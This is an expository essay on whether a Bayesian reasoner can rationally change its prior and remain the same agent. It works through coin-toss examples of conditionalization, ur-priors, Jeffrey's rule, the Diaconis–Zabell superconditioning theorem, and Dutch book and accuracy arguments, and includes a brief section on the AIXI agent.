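# Changing a prior: whether a Bayesian reasoner that does so is still the same agent

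## Priors, updating and the standard model of a reasoner

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent forms beliefs and chooses actions under uncertainty. It describes an agent by a probability assignment, which measures how strongly the agent believes each claim; a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is for the agent; and a rule for choosing actions from the two. In the theory, beliefs change only through updating on evidence, and the agent's prior is the probability assignment it has before any updating.

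Real reasoners also seem to change their priors, as when a physicist thinks of a theory that no one had considered, or a person discovers that a lifelong conviction came from an upbringing that had nothing to do with its truth. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a Bayesian reasoner can do this rationally, and about whether the reasoner is still the same agent afterward. Much of the dispute depends on what "prior" means in the standard theory.

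### States, probabilities and updating

Suppose a reasoner is about to watch three tosses of a coin that is either fair or two-headed. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the coin being fair and 0.1 to it being two-headed. A state is a complete description of everything that matters in the problem, which here means the kind of coin and the results of all three tosses. There are nine states, eight for the sequences a fair coin could produce and one for the two-headed coin, which can only land heads. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "the first toss lands heads" contains five states, four with the fair coin and one with the two-headed coin.

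A probability assignment gives each event a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* lists three rules the numbers must obey. No number is negative, the set of all states gets 1, and if two events cannot occur together, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Philosophers often call these numbers credences, or degrees of belief. When there are finitely many states, the numbers given to each state determine the probability of every event. Each of the eight fair-coin states gets 0.9 ÷ 8 = 0.1125, and the two-headed state gets 0.1.

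Now the coin lands heads three times. The standard rule for responding is conditionalization. The reasoner first drops to zero every state that the evidence rules out, which removes seven of the nine. It then scales up the survivors by a common factor until they sum to 1. The survivors are "fair coin, three heads" at 0.1125 and the two-headed state at 0.1, together 0.2125. The new probabilities are therefore 0.1125 ÷ 0.2125 = 9/17, about 0.53, for the fair coin and 8/17, about 0.47, for the two-headed one. In general, for any event A and evidence E,

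P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The new assignment is the posterior. A suspicion that began at one in ten has become nearly an even bet.

Bayesian updating rules out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, so their ratios stay the same. The odds of "fair coin, three heads" to the two-headed state are 9 to 8 both before and after the tosses, because three heads occur in both states and cannot favour either.

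In the philosopher John Earman's formulation of conditionalization, which Rescorla (2016) quotes as representative, E must be the strongest proposition the reasoner learns for sure, so a reasoner who saw three heads may not condition only on "at least one head". The formula is also undefined when P(E) is zero. Conditionalization makes certainties permanent, as Meacham points out in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. If any toss had landed tails, the probability that the coin was two-headed would have dropped to zero, and no later run of heads could have raised it.

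### From belief to action

A utility function assigns each outcome a number measuring how good it is for the agent. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose someone offers the reasoner a bet worth 3 units of utility if the coin is two-headed and −2 if it is fair. The bet's expected utility is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5 before any toss, and 8/17 × 3 − 9/17 × 2 = 6/17, or about 0.35, after three heads. Refusing is worth 0 in both cases, so an agent that maximizes expected utility refuses the bet before any toss but accepts it after three heads.

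A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations. If the offer comes after the third toss, "take the bet after three heads, refuse it otherwise" is a policy, and the reasoner can evaluate it before the first toss. It gains 3 in a state with probability 0.1, loses 2 in a state with probability 0.1125, and yields 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.075. No other policy for this bet does better, because the bet is a sure loss once a tail has come up. The reasoner needs only the utilities and the prior to rank the policies, since the prior already assigns a probability to every history.

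### Two uses of the word "prior"

In statistics and a good deal of philosophy, "prior" means whatever the reasoner believed just before the latest piece of evidence. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, uses the word this way for a scientist's degree of belief in a hypothesis before an experiment. Every update changes a prior in this sense, and there is nothing puzzling about that. After two heads, the coin-watcher's probability for the two-headed coin is 4/13, about 0.31, which is both the posterior of the second toss and the prior of the third.

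In the other use, the prior is the full set of probabilities that the reasoner starts with, assigned over all complete histories, and the reasoner always applies new evidence to that same assignment. Meacham calls it an ur-prior. Under the corresponding rule, a reasoner's credences at any time should equal its ur-prior conditional on the evidence it has at that time. An ur-prior need not be a state of mind that anyone was ever in. Some philosophers use the term for a person's first credences, but others use it for the standards by which a person weighs evidence, or for any function that stands in the right relation to the person's beliefs over time.

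When nothing goes wrong, the two uses lead to the same numbers: 4/13, updated on one more head, gives 8/17. When something does go wrong, they can lead to different numbers. Suppose the reasoner mistakenly writes down 1/2 instead of 4/13 after the second toss. If it treats 1/2 as its prior for the third toss, it arrives at 2/3. If it instead conditions its starting assignment on all three heads, it arrives at 8/17, and the mistake has no effect. Meacham counts the correction of such errors among the reasons someone might prefer the ur-prior rule.

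From here on, "prior" means the reasoner's whole starting assignment of probabilities. It settles in advance what the reasoner would come to believe after any course of evidence, and even whether the reasoner learns from experience in the ordinary way. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has observed a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on the prior, the probability that the next raven is black may rise, stay the same or fall, and the probability rules together with conditionalization permit all three. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require, for instance, that a reasoner spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

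### The standard belief model

The economist Robin Hanson sets out the usual formal model in a few lines. As Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, describes it, the model consists of a finite set of states, one prior for each agent, and an information partition for each agent at each time. A partition divides the states into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. If ω is the true state and Π_t(ω) is the cell around it at time t, the agent's probability for an event E at that time is

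P(E | Π_t(ω)).

Modellers commonly also assume that cells of the partition may split but never merge, so the agent forgets nothing. In the coin example, all nine states begin in one cell. The first toss splits it into a cell of five states (heads) and a cell of four (tails). After the third toss there are eight cells, seven with a single state and one with the two states consistent with three heads. The table shows the case where every toss lands heads.

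| Heads seen | States in the cell | Prior probability of the cell | Probability of the two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.55 | 2/11 (0.18) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.325 | 4/13 (0.31) |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2125 | 8/17 (0.47) |

Each entry in the last column is 0.1 divided by the entry to its left, and learning in this model consists entirely of that division. The reasoner could be in any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 cells, counting the one before the first toss and those after each of the three tosses. Anyone who knew its prior and its partitions could write down its beliefs in all fifteen before the first toss. Two reasoners with the same evidence can disagree only if their priors differ. For example, a reasoner that started with a probability of 0.5 for the two-headed coin would assign it 8/9 after the same three heads.

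Hanson points out that in the standard model every prior is common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, know that the others know it, and so on. No agent can be unsure of any agent's prior, including its own. This is because a prior is a function on the set of states, and no state contains a description of it. An agent therefore can't assign a probability to "my prior is too optimistic", since the model has no such event. Hanson aims to enlarge the model so that agents can have beliefs about where their priors came from.

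### The assumption in the open

Most presentations build the fixed prior into their definitions, where it is easy to overlook, but the computer scientists Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern state it as a separate condition in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. They work with runs, which are complete, moment-by-moment histories of an agent and its environment. At each moment the agent has a local state, which encodes what it has observed so far, and it cannot distinguish situations in which that state is the same. They measure belief by plausibility, a generalization of probability whose values need not be numbers, only partially ordered. The agent has a plausibility assessment at every moment, but the general framework does not constrain how one assessment leads to the next. An agent could think rain more plausible than sun on Monday and reverse the ranking on Tuesday, having learned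 only that a day had passed.

The condition that Friedman and Halpern call PRIOR removes this freedom by requiring a single plausibility measure over whole runs. At every moment, the agent must rank the events it still considers possible exactly as this measure ranks the runs on which they occur. If the agent also knows what time it is and has perfect recall, it updates step by step, carrying its last assessment forward and discarding whatever its new knowledge excludes. The relative plausibility of two sets of runs stays the same unless the new knowledge is incompatible with one of them, which generalizes the 9-to-8 ratio of the coin example. Without perfect recall, yesterday's assessment may not be enough to determine today's.

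Beliefs can still change sharply under PRIOR. In Friedman and Halpern's example, an agent tests a circuit for broken components, and its prior treats explanations with fewer faults as more plausible. Suppose the tests so far fit a failure of component 1, a failure of component 3, or a joint failure of components 2 and 7. The agent then believes that either 1 or 3 has failed. If the next test rules out every single-fault explanation, the agent discards both explanations at once and turns to the two-fault explanations that still fit. Its prior ranked two-fault explanations next from the beginning, although an onlooker might well conclude that the agent's whole outlook had changed.

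Friedman and Halpern use priors to bring together two theories of belief change. Belief revision covers how to absorb information that contradicts earlier beliefs, and belief update covers how to keep up with a world that has changed. They show that an agent can do either by conditioning its prior on new information, and that the main differences between the two theories are differences in the prior. A dramatic change of mind therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent's prior has changed.

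### AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used the same model to introduce AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes AIXI as the limiting case of Bayesian agents, where the class of environments is the largest that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can express. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains the simplest version term by term. In that version, the agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, for a fixed lifetime. The hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing those observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits reduce its starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI learns by eliminating programs whose output conflicts with the history so far, and it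 picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the programs that remain. Random environments need no special treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones, much as the fair coin above is a mixture of eight definite sequences.

Hutter calls AIXI complete because it specifies a prior, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves that choice open. This seems too strong. The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it, and in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) this machine supplies the prior. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report the usual reply that any such machine can simulate any other by adding a fixed length to the program, but they grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It can matter a great deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior",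 under which the agent strongly expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. An agent with this prior may never come to act well, because it avoids the departures that would prove this expectation wrong, and AIXI's definition has no step for replacing a bad prior with a better one.

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. It is uncomputable, so it is not among the computable environments it considers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging while he works out which game he is playing. AIXI's prior is likewise part of the agent, while its hypotheses are all about the environment. Theories of agents inside their world give up this separation.

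Suppose that after three heads the coin-watcher decides that its prior for the two-headed coin should have been 0.5 instead of 0.1. Its probability for the two-headed coin should now be 8/9, which is odds of 72 to 9. No series of tosses could have produced those odds from its original prior. The odds start at 1 to 9, each head doubles them and a tail reduces them to zero, so six heads give 64 to 9 and seven give 128 to 9. A modeller could add states and kinds of evidence until some observation had the right effect, but the prior over the larger set of states would also be fixed. The standard model cannot represent a change in the prior itself, so it leaves open what a reasoner has done when it makes such a change, and whether it is still the same agent afterwards.

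## Telling a change of prior from an update

Suppose the coin-watcher's probability for the two-headed coin goes from 0.1 to 8/17. It may have seen three heads, or it may have seen no tosses and decided that 0.1 was a bad prior. The probabilities before and after are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell an update from a change of prior.

The philosopher Isaac Levi separates the cases by identifying two things that together fix a person's credences. One is their state of full belief, which is everything they are certain of. The other is what he calls a confirmational commitment, a rule that specifies what their credences would be in each possible state of full belief. The coin-watcher's commitment fixes its credences in all fifteen cells of its partitions. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, argues that credences cannot coherently change unless the full beliefs or the commitment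 change.

An update changes only the full beliefs. Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, considers commitments that are themselves built by conditionalization, so that the credences for a larger body of evidence are those for a smaller one, conditional on the difference. For these, a person's new credences equal the old ones conditional on the new evidence if and only if the same commitment is in force before and after. He treats a change of commitment as the same thing as a change in the prior that a Bayesian uses for updating. A reasoner with prior P has therefore changed its prior when it comes to use another assignment P′, so that for at least one event A and one possible body of evidence E,

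P′(A | E) ≠ P(A | E).

E can be any evidence that the original prior covered, including no evidence at all, and the reasoner need never receive it.

A change of prior and an update differ in what happens when evidence is withdrawn. Suppose the coin-watcher finds out that someone forged the record of the three heads. If it had updated on that record, it now goes back to 0.1, but if it had changed its prior, it has no evidence to withdraw and stays at 8/17. Withdrawing evidence isn't itself a change of prior, and Levi treats it as reversing an update under an unchanged commitment. Step-by-step conditionalization doesn't allow this, because it makes certainties permanent, and Meacham lists the loss of evidence among the complaints that have led philosophers to ur-priors. He also lists changes in what a person looks for in a theory. A scientist who comes to care more about simplicity will assign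 different credences on the same data, which is a change of prior by the definition above.

### A prior over priors

Some updates look much like changes of prior. Suppose the coin came from one of two bags. In the ordinary bag 10% of the coins are two-headed, and in the trick bag 50% are. The reasoner gives the ordinary bag a probability of 3/4 and the trick bag 1/4. This is a hierarchical prior, which assigns probabilities to several candidate priors. The reasoner's overall probability for a two-headed coin is 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

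Three heads have a probability of 0.2125 if the coin came from the ordinary bag and 0.5625 if it came from the trick bag. After seeing them, the reasoner gives the ordinary bag 17/32 and the trick bag 15/32, and its probability for a two-headed coin rises to 2/3. Its overall assignment of probabilities to bags, coins and tosses together is still the one it started with, even though the odds between the bags have gone from 3 to 1 to nearly even, as if it had moved partway from a prior of 0.1 to a prior of 0.5. It would change its prior only if it altered the 3-to-1 weights without evidence, or added a third bag that it had never considered. Assigning probabilities to the weights themselves only moves the fixed assignment up a level.

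A reasoner can also be torn between two priors without giving either a weight. Levi thinks a person who doubts a prior should first treat both it and its rival, and every mixture of the two, as permissible, because moving directly from one exact prior to another begs the question against the first. A coin-watcher who did this with priors of 0.1 and 0.5 that the coin is two-headed would start with the range 0.1 to 0.5, and three heads would move it to 8/17 to 8/9. Later tosses would move the range again, but none would favour one prior over the other, since the reasoner gave them no weights for evidence to shift. Going from an exact 0.1 to the range is already a change of commitment.

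### Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalization requires the reasoner to become certain of something, and experience often doesn't make people certain. *Belief revision generalized* (Dietrich, List and Bradley 2010) gives the example of Kotaro, a Japanese academic who has applied for a job in the UK. The head of the department telephones with the result, but has a thick Irish accent, and Kotaro gets only a vague impression that he has the job. If the only possible worlds are "appointed" and "not appointed", conditionalization can raise the probability of an appointment only by raising it to 1.

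The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Divide the states into events B₁, …, Bₙ, exactly one of which is true. The experience gives these events new probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. The reasoner adopts those, keeps all its probabilities conditional on each Bᵢ, and works out the rest:

P_new(A) = P(A | B₁) q₁ + … + P(A | Bₙ) qₙ.

Suppose the coin-watcher glimpses the first toss in poor light and becomes 80% sure that it landed heads. The probability that the coin is two-headed is 2/11 given heads and 0 given tails, so the new probability that it is two-headed is 0.8 × 2/11 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.145. If the light had been good, q would have been 1 for heads, and the rule would have given 2/11, the same as conditionalization.

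Dietrich and his co-authors derive both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule from the same two requirements. The new beliefs must fit what the agent has learnt, and they must preserve every conditional probability on which the input has no bearing. The input has no bearing on a conditional probability, in their sense, only if that probability could still take any value while the rest of the belief state stayed fixed. Suppose someone learns that there is a 0.9 probability that Richard has gone out. That input alone allows any probability that he is wearing a jacket, but if he never wears a jacket indoors, the probability can't be more than 0.9. With three or more possible worlds, no rule for Jeffrey's kind of input can fit the input and also preserve every probability that the input alone leaves free. Under their definition, conditionalization is the only rule that meets both requirements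 when the agent learns that an event has occurred, and Jeffrey's rule is the only one when the agent learns new probabilities for a partition. When the agent learns new conditional probabilities, the same requirements lead to a third rule, named after the philosopher Ernst Adams.

Jeffrey's formula doesn't determine whether a shift is an update or a change of prior, because it puts no condition on where the new probabilities come from. Suppose the coin-watcher decides, for no reason, to replace its starting probability of 0.1 for the two-headed coin with 0.5, without changing its view of how fair coins behave. This is a Jeffrey shift over the partition into "fair" and "two-headed", with q equal to 0.5 for each. If the partition gives every state its own cell, the formula allows any new assignment, provided that no state goes from zero to a positive probability.

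Levi lists the possible readings of a Jeffrey shift. The person may have become certain of something that a richer set of propositions would include, such as "it looked like heads to me", or changed commitment, or done both. Or the person may be unable to justify the change, even in retrospect. The first reading is plausible for the glimpse in poor light if the reasoner was already inclined to trust such glimpses to that degree. The shift is then an update, and the state space was too coarse to contain the evidence. The decision to start from 0.5 is a change of prior because it isn't based on any such evidence.

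### Folding a revision into a larger prior

If a richer state space can turn a Jeffrey shift into an update, perhaps it can do the same for every change of prior. Suppose the coin-watcher plans to ask a dealer how common two-headed coins are. If the dealer calls them common, it will raise its prior for a two-headed coin from 0.1 to 0.5, and if the dealer calls them rare, it will lower it to 0.05. A modeller can add the dealer's answer to the description of each state. If the coin-watcher gives "common" a probability of 1/9 and "rare" 8/9, its overall probability for a two-headed coin is still 1/9 × 0.5 + 8/9 × 0.05 = 0.1. The planned changes of prior are then ordinary conditionalization on the dealer's answer.

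The general construction starts with a list of the possible prompts for a revision. Pᵢ is the probability assignment the reasoner would adopt after prompt i, and bᵢ is the probability given to that prompt. A larger assignment gives the combination of state s and prompt i the probability bᵢ × Pᵢ(s). Conditioning this larger assignment on prompt i produces exactly Pᵢ, so any revision a reasoner can foresee seems to be an update of a larger prior that never changes.

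This conclusion is too strong. The larger prior must also agree with the reasoner's present probabilities, which requires

P(s) = b₁P₁(s) + … + bₙPₙ(s) for every state s.

Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. A set of foreseen revisions fits into a larger prior if and only if the present prior is an average of the assignments they lead to, weighted by the probabilities of the prompts. Suppose the coin-watcher foresees that it will move from 0.1 to 0.5 whatever the dealer says. Any weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, so the revision doesn't fit into a larger prior, even though the reasoner foresees it perfectly. Moving to 0.5 now, as someone might suggest, would still be a change of prior, just an earlier one.

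Van Fraassen and Halpern, in *Updating Probability*, derive the same condition in a different way. They require that a person's probabilities be able to match, and keep matching, the proportions in some population. They show that a policy for changing one's mind meets this requirement exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. Equivalently, a person's current expected value for any quantity must lie within the range of expected values they might have later. The condition generalizes the reflection principle, according to which a person's present credences should be the average of the credences they expect to have.

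### The superconditioning theorem

Reasoners also make revisions that they didn't foresee, and a modeller can still ask afterwards whether some larger prior would have produced them. The mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this in 1982 for sets of states that are finite or countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A shift from P to Q is representable as conditioning in a larger space if and only if there is a constant B such that

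Q(s) ≤ B × P(s) for every state s.

In other words, there must be a limit to the factor by which any state's probability grows.

Suppose a reasoner gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.5 each, and then moves to 0.9 and 0.1. The largest growth is for rain, where 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so B = 1.8 will do. The modeller now invents an event E that has probability Q(s) ÷ (B × P(s)) in each state s. This comes to 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 if it rains and 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9 if it doesn't. The larger space has four cells:

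| | E occurs | E does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| No rain | 1/18 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Total | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1 |

The right-hand column is the original prior. Conditioning on E gives rain a probability of 1/2 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9, as required. The condition is also necessary. A state's prior probability can't be smaller than the joint probability of that state and E, which is Q(s) times the probability of E. Dividing by the probability of E gives the inequality, with B equal to 1 over that probability.

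The coin-watcher's change of prior also passes the test. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 multiplies the probability of the two-headed coin by 5. With B = 5, the invented event has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 0.5 ÷ (5 × 0.9) = 1/9 if it is fair. Any event nine times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one would have had the same effect, but no series of tosses is such an event.

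However, the shift doesn't determine the event. In the rain example, B could also be 3.6, which would make E half as probable in each state but still move the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9. If E had not occurred, the reasoner would have been certain of no rain with B = 1.8, but would have given rain a probability of 9/26, or about 0.35, with B = 3.6.

When there are finitely many states, a suitable B exists unless some state goes from zero to a positive probability. So nearly every change of mind meets this condition, including those caused by forgetting, manipulation or misinformation, which Huttegger says are not responses to evidence. With infinitely many states, the theorem excludes more. Suppose a reasoner expects someone to toss a fair coin until it lands tails, so that a run of n tosses has probability (1/2)ⁿ. It then decides, without any evidence, that the coin lands heads two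 times in three, which gives a run of n tosses the probability (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. No run had probability zero before, but the change multiplies the probability of a run of n tosses by (2/3)(4/3)ⁿ⁻¹, which increases without limit as n grows. So no larger prior could have produced this change by conditioning. The opposite change, from two-thirds back to a fair coin, can be represented with B = 1.5.

A change that raises a state's probability from zero can never be represented as conditioning in a larger space, however many states there are. If a state has probability zero, so does its overlap with every event in the larger space, and conditioning leaves it at zero. Suppose the coin-watcher gave a two-tailed coin probability zero, and after thinking about it gives it one chance in a hundred. A larger prior that produced this result by conditioning would have to give the two-tailed coin some probability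 from the start, so it would not agree with the reasoner's original prior. The same holds for a possibility that had not occurred to the reasoner, if the modeller represents it as a state with probability zero.

### Priors shared by momentary selves

Some philosophers doubt that a person's beliefs yesterday constrain what they should believe today. The version that Timothy Williamson introduced and Sarah Moss developed applies the ur-prior rule at each moment. On this version, the rationality of today's momentary self depends on its relation to the underlying prior and not directly on yesterday's self. Huttegger asks how much the shared prior still requires these momentary selves to agree.

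The credences a person actually had, taken alone, are very little help in telling a change of prior from an update. By an extension of the Diaconis–Zabell theorem, two assignments can come from one prior P whenever there is a number B such that neither assignment gives any proposition more than B times its probability under P. A person could be certain of a claim on Monday and of its negation on Tuesday, and both assignments could still come from P, provided that P gave some probability to each.

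The requirement is stricter if we consider every credence the person might have had at each time. Huttegger proves that two sets of possible posteriors can share a prior if and only if some weighted average of the first set equals some weighted average of the second. Suppose a person's probability that a coin is two-headed would be either 0.2 or 0.4 on Monday, depending on the evidence, and either 0.3 or 0.7 on Tuesday. Any prior between 0.3 and 0.4 could have led to both sets. If Tuesday's possibilities were 0.5 and 0.7 instead, no prior could have led to both.

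He also states the result as a test with bets, adapted from the economist Dov Samet's work on games. Two sets of posteriors lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that every member of one set expects to win and every member of the other expects to lose. In the failing example, take a bet that wins 0.55 if the coin is two-headed and loses 0.45 if it isn't. Its expected value is p − 0.45, where p is the probability of a two-headed coin. This is negative for 0.2 and 0.4 but positive for 0.5 and 0.7, so the person would take one side of the bet on Monday and the other on Tuesday, whatever the evidence on either day. Huttegger concludes that the underlying prior acts as a "glue" between momentary selves. His theorem describes what follows if they have such a prior, but doesn't show that they must have one.

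The test also misses many changes of prior. After one toss, a coin-watcher who started at 0.1 will have a probability of 0 or 2/11. If it then replaces its starting probability with 0.5, it will have a probability of 0 or 2/3. Any number between 0 and 2/11 is a weighted average of each set, so by this test the two sets could share a prior, even though the reasoner has changed its prior. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that both sets came from a single prior, though failing it does show that they didn't.

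### Whether the reasoner held the larger prior

Huttegger takes the existence of the larger space as, at best, a necessary condition for rational learning, because the events in it might be mathematical artifacts that correspond to nothing the agent could have learnt. He gives the example of an agent who will end up with one of two sets of beliefs, and who in either case will give a probability of 9/10 to having ended up with the other. This agent is badly wrong about itself, but its shift can still be represented as conditioning as long as its prior is an average of the two sets.

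Sometimes the larger space does describe something real. Huttegger cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of a machine whose probabilities, as its engineer sees them, shift in ways that aren't conditionalization. In the machine's own code, the same shifts may be conditionalization on events that the engineer has no access to. One could check this by examining the code. For a person, Dietrich and his co-authors doubt that the larger space usually describes anything real. To treat Kotaro's telephone call as an ordinary update, a modeller would have to give him prior probabilities for every sound that might have reached his ear, though he had probably never imagined an accent like the one he heard. Diaconis and Zabell called prior probabilities for many kinds of sensory experience "forced, unrealistic, or impossible".

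Dietrich and colleagues also describe Ann, an employer who must decide whether to hire Bob. She gives him an even chance of being competent. Competent candidates are more likely to have work experience, so she writes to ask whether he has any. She plans to hire him if he does, since his chance of being competent would then be 4/5. His reply is badly written, a possibility she had never considered. Before reading his answer, she lowers his chance of being competent to 1/8. She then learns that he does have experience, which raises the chance only to 4/11, and she turns him down.

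A modeller can include this by giving Ann, from the start, a probability of a badly written letter for each of four kinds of candidate, defined by competence and experience. But Ann made her plan without any such probabilities. The authors add that the enlarged model might not even predict her decision, because its prediction depends on the four probabilities, and the most plausible values might lead her to hire the candidate. They accept that as-if models of this kind are sometimes useful.

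A defender of the fixed prior could reply that Ann's standards for judging candidates already settled how she would react to a badly written letter, whether or not she had thought of one. This is reasonable in Ann's case, since she would probably have reacted the same way on any other day, but much less so for someone who lowers the same number out of irritation or after a drink. Yet the superconditioning theorem provides a larger prior for that person too. The defender therefore needs evidence of how the person was disposed, before the letter arrived, to respond to it, and the probabilities before and after the letter don't provide that.

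## The arguments for keeping a prior fixed

The rules of probability constrain a reasoner's credences at a single moment. Before any toss, they require the coin-watcher to give the two-headed coin a probability of 8/17 conditional on three heads, but they don't require its unconditional credence to become 8/17 after it sees three heads. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out this gap in 1967. He called the missing step the "dynamic assumption" and complained that Bayesians relied on it without arguing for it. Not all Bayesians accept the assumption in its strict form. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, calls himself a Bayesian but adds that he isn't one by Hacking's definition, or by Levi's.

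Philosophers have offered several arguments for keeping a prior fixed. Most are arguments for conditionalization, but they also apply to the prior, because a reasoner that only conditionalizes never changes its prior.

### A sure loss

The best-known argument is David Lewis's diachronic Dutch book argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and in a diachronic one the reasoner makes the bets at different times. The argument has four premises.

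1. A reasoner's credences fix the prices it considers fair. If its credence in A is 0.6, it will buy or sell for 0.6 a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.
2. The reasoner has a rule, fixed in advance, that will give it a credence in A after learning E that differs from its present credence in A given E.
3. A bookmaker who knows the rule can offer it bets that it considers fair when it makes them, but that together lose money whatever happens.
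4. A reasoner whose credences and rule expose it to such a loss is irrational.

Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the reasoner gives E a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.6 given E, but plans to give A a probability of only 0.4 if it learns E. Today it pays 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and the bookmaker agrees to cancel the ticket and refund the price if E doesn't occur. It also bets 0.1 at even odds that E will occur. If E occurs, it sells the ticket back for 0.4, which it then considers fair. It loses 0.1 whether or not E occurs.

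| | E occurs | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A | −0.6 | 0 (refunded) |
| Resale of the ticket | +0.4 | no sale |
| Even bet on E | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Whether A is true makes no difference, because the reasoner no longer holds the ticket. In general, the loss is the gap between the two credences multiplied by the probability of E, here 0.2 × 0.5. If the reasoner planned to raise its credence instead, the bookmaker would buy the ticket from it and sell it back at the higher price, and the bet on E would stay the same. A planned change that depends on no evidence is even easier to exploit. If the coin-watcher knows that tomorrow it will replace its credence of 0.1 in the two-headed coin with 0.5, it will sell a ticket on that coin for 0.1 today and buy it back for 0.5 tomorrow, losing 0.4.

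One objection is that the bookmaker must know the plan. Someone who knew only that the reasoner would depart from conditionalization, and not in which direction, couldn't tell which side of the bets to take. Defenders reply that the bookmaker is only there to reveal a fault in the reasoner. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, gives his own diachronic Dutch book and says that it doesn't matter whether the bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit. The fault, in his version, is that the reasoner knowingly and avoidably makes transactions that are sure to reduce its wealth. But a reasoner that knows its own plan can also avoid the loss by foreseeing that it would resell the ticket for 0.4 and declining to buy it for 0.6. Premise 1 is therefore doubtful for a reasoner that looks ahead.

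Premise 2 limits the argument more severely. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that someone with no rule set in advance can pick a new probability in any way after learning the evidence without being open to a Dutch book. The bookmaker has to place the early bets before the change, and without a rule there is nothing to base them on. A physicist who thinks of a theory that no one had considered, for example, had no rule for revising her probabilities when this happened. So even if the argument is sound, it counts only against planning to depart from one's prior, and many of the changes that seem most reasonable are unplanned.

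### Two people who disagree

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen argued against premise 4 by showing that two people can together suffer the same loss. Suppose Ana gives E a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.6 given E, while Ben gives A a probability of 0.4 given E. Ana buys a ticket on A for 0.6, refundable if E doesn't occur, and makes the even bet on E. Ben sells a ticket on A for 0.4 on the same refundable terms. They can make all these bets at the same moment. If E occurs, together they pay 0.6 for one ticket, receive 0.4 for the other and win 0.1 on the even bet. If E doesn't occur, the tickets are refunded and they lose 0.1 on the even bet. Their disagreement about A makes them certain to lose 0.1 between them, but it doesn't make either of them irrational.

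The loss therefore shows only that two sets of credences differ. To show that the person is irrational, a defender of fixed priors needs a further reason why one person's credences on Monday and Friday should fit together when Ana's and Ben's need not. A married couple with a joint bank account can reasonably disagree about whether it will rain, even though the whole loss falls on their shared money, so the fact that a single person bears the whole loss is not reason enough.

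Christensen's case also shows that the Dutch book argument can't establish that a reasoner must keep its prior to remain one agent. The argument works only if the earlier and later reasoner are more closely connected than Ana and Ben are, so it can't be used to prove that connection.

### Expected accuracy

Another argument is based on accuracy instead of bets. Its premises are that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, that a rational reasoner should follow the plan for changing its credences that it expects to leave them most accurate, and that this plan is always conditionalization.

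The simplest case involves no evidence at all. On a common measure, squared error, a credence of x in a claim has an error of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. A reasoner whose credence is 0.7 expects a credence of x to have an error of

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)².

A reasoner whose prior for a claim is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 if it keeps that prior and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. Changing the prior by any amount adds the square of that amount to the expected error, so the reasoner expects to do best by keeping its prior.

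The argument that a reasoner should keep its prior because it expects that prior to be the most accurate depends on how one measures error. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a reasoner with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others. Absolute error, the distance between the credence and the truth, is not strictly proper. A reasoner with a credence of 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 if it keeps that credence but only 0.3 if it raises it to 1. Defenders of the argument therefore have to exclude such measures. If their only reason for doing so is that these measures reward changes of mind without evidence, they come close to assuming their conclusion.

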